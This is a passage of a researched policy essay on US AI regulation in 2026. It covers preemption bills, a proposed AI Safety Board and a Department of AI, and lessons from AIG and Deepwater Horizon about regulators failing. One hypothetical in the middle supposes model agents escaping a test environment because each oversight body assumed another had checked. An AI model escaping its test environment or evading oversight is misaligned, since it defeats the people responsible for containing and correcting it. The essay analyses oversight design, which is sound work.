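| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Would displace rules on developing AI for three years |
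| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Would displace rules on three specific functions |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Would override state AI laws |

A Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, wrote both House proposals. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the first did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft offered more in return for preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people involved saw a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one with a chance before 2027.

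Companies object to the cost of following different rules in each state. They can also argue that the strictest state ends up setting policy for the whole country, because a developer cannot easily build a separate model for each state. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. But most of these concern particular uses, such as deepfakes and hiring tools, and the House draft would have left states free to regulate use. The three main state laws on frontier models share most of their definitions, so differing state rules are a smaller problem for frontier developers now than they may become.

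Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have proposed their own federal rules. OpenAI published its blueprint in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's plan would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other safety groups asked for a federal law with binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations and minimum requirements that states could exceed. Two weeks earlier, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) had called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". State lawmakers can fairly point out that they passed laws while Congress was still debating.

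Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. The executive order stays in force unless Trump withdraws it, a court blocks it or Congress overrides him. Preemption may therefore survive through a bargain in which Democrats accept limits on state laws in exchange for binding federal standards.

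### Two proposals for a federal body

Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in September 2026. Schatz wanted Congress to set rules before something "horrifying" happened, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). The day before Schatz and Warner introduced their bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a new government department.

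| | AI Safety Board | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
| Place in government | Inside the Commerce Department | Cabinet-level department |
| Main task | Evaluate risks and set enforceable standards | Approve advanced AI and enforce a ban on superintelligence |
| Maximum penalty | $250,000 per violation per day | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

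Mills says the Board would be permanent. Its daily fines would be much heavier than California's, since a year-long violation could cost $91 million. But a company that broke one rule for 30 days would owe at most $7.5 million, far less than the $100 million the developer in an earlier example expected to gain by releasing a model a month early. The Board would need to find many violations at once or have the power to stop the release.

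The Sanders-Casar bill would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

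Under the bill's definitions, the department might have to ban models that millions of people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes a clause against systems with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate it.

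Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### When each body assumes another has checked

The American insurer AIG had several regulators before it nearly collapsed in 2008. State officials supervised its insurance companies, and a federal office that specialised in savings banks supervised the parent company. A subsidiary had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage-related debt, and no regulator effectively controlled that risk. The government's rescue grew to about $182 billion.

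AI oversight could fail in a similar way. Suppose CAISI tests a new model's hacking ability but leaves the security of the developer's test environment to an auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which requires only that government experts evaluate the model. They have, so the auditor approves. The AI Office in Brussels sees both reports and decides it can safely examine another company first. None of the three has checked whether the model's agents can escape the test environment.

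Overlapping authorities are valuable only if their checks are independent. Suppose a single agency would miss a serious flaw 10% of the time, while each of three smaller bodies would miss it 30% of the time. If the three work independently, they all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each relies on the others and does less work, so that it misses the flaw 70% of the time, all three miss it 34% of the time. If they all rely on a developer's report that leaves out the flaw, they may miss it every time.

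A shared register would help anyone see which dangers have not been tested. It could list each danger, the version of the model tested and the body that tested it. Some bodies should still repeat important tests without seeing earlier results.

### When one agency fails and nothing stands behind it

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service sold drilling rights, collected the revenue and regulated the safety of American offshore wells. It had a few dozen inspectors for thousands of facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. The Coast Guard checked rigs as vessels but did not oversee the wells. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The government then split the agency's conflicting jobs among separate bodies.

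Suppose Congress created an AI Safety Board and abolished state laws on frontier AI at the same time. A later government might cut the Board from 100 specialists to 20, or appoint members who wanted to work for AI companies afterwards. The states could no longer require audits, as Illinois does, or safety frameworks, as California does. Even if they got their powers back, they would need time to pass new laws and hire staff.

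Under the Sanders-Casar bill, AI development would stay paused until the Department of AI was ready, so Congress could prolong the pause by underfunding the department. A longer pause would protect the public better if the models were dangerous, but it could also block useful ones for years. A department captured by industry would remove that protection by granting charters too easily.

Courts may not provide a backup either. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims that its design was unsafe. A federal law giving an AI agency similar power to approve models would need to state clearly that victims could still sue.

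### A lead agency with others behind it

Governments can centralise the work that needs rare expertise without centralising every power. A federal agency could run the main testing laboratory and set minimum standards, while states kept their own investigators and courts. The EU already divides the work similarly, as the AI Office oversees models and national authorities oversee most uses.

The FRONTIER Act contains parts of such a design. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the Act would create a federal emergency power and leave states free to regulate deployment. It would count a developer as large if it had $50 million in revenue and spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. This would cover some well-funded start-ups that are not subject to California's fines.

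According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would need annual audits, and the reports would go to a senior Commerce Department official, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in. If the federal agency ignored a bad report, a state could use the evidence in a deception case, provided the preemption clause allowed such cases. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also provides for licensed assessors to judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate, which Illinois does not require of its auditors.

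ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the earlier draft included protections for them. This is a serious gap, because sharing audit reports among several authorities helps much less if a developer has hidden the problem from its auditor.

A federal minimum would preserve more state power than the FRONTIER Act, but it could leave companies with many different rules. American car emissions law offers a compromise. California can set stricter standards with federal permission, and other states can then choose either the federal standards or California's. Because they cannot write a third set, manufacturers face at most two. For AI, Congress could similarly let states choose between the federal minimum and one stricter set of rules. It should guarantee that choice in the law,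 because California's power to set stricter standards depends on federal permission, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of the state's permissions for cars and trucks.
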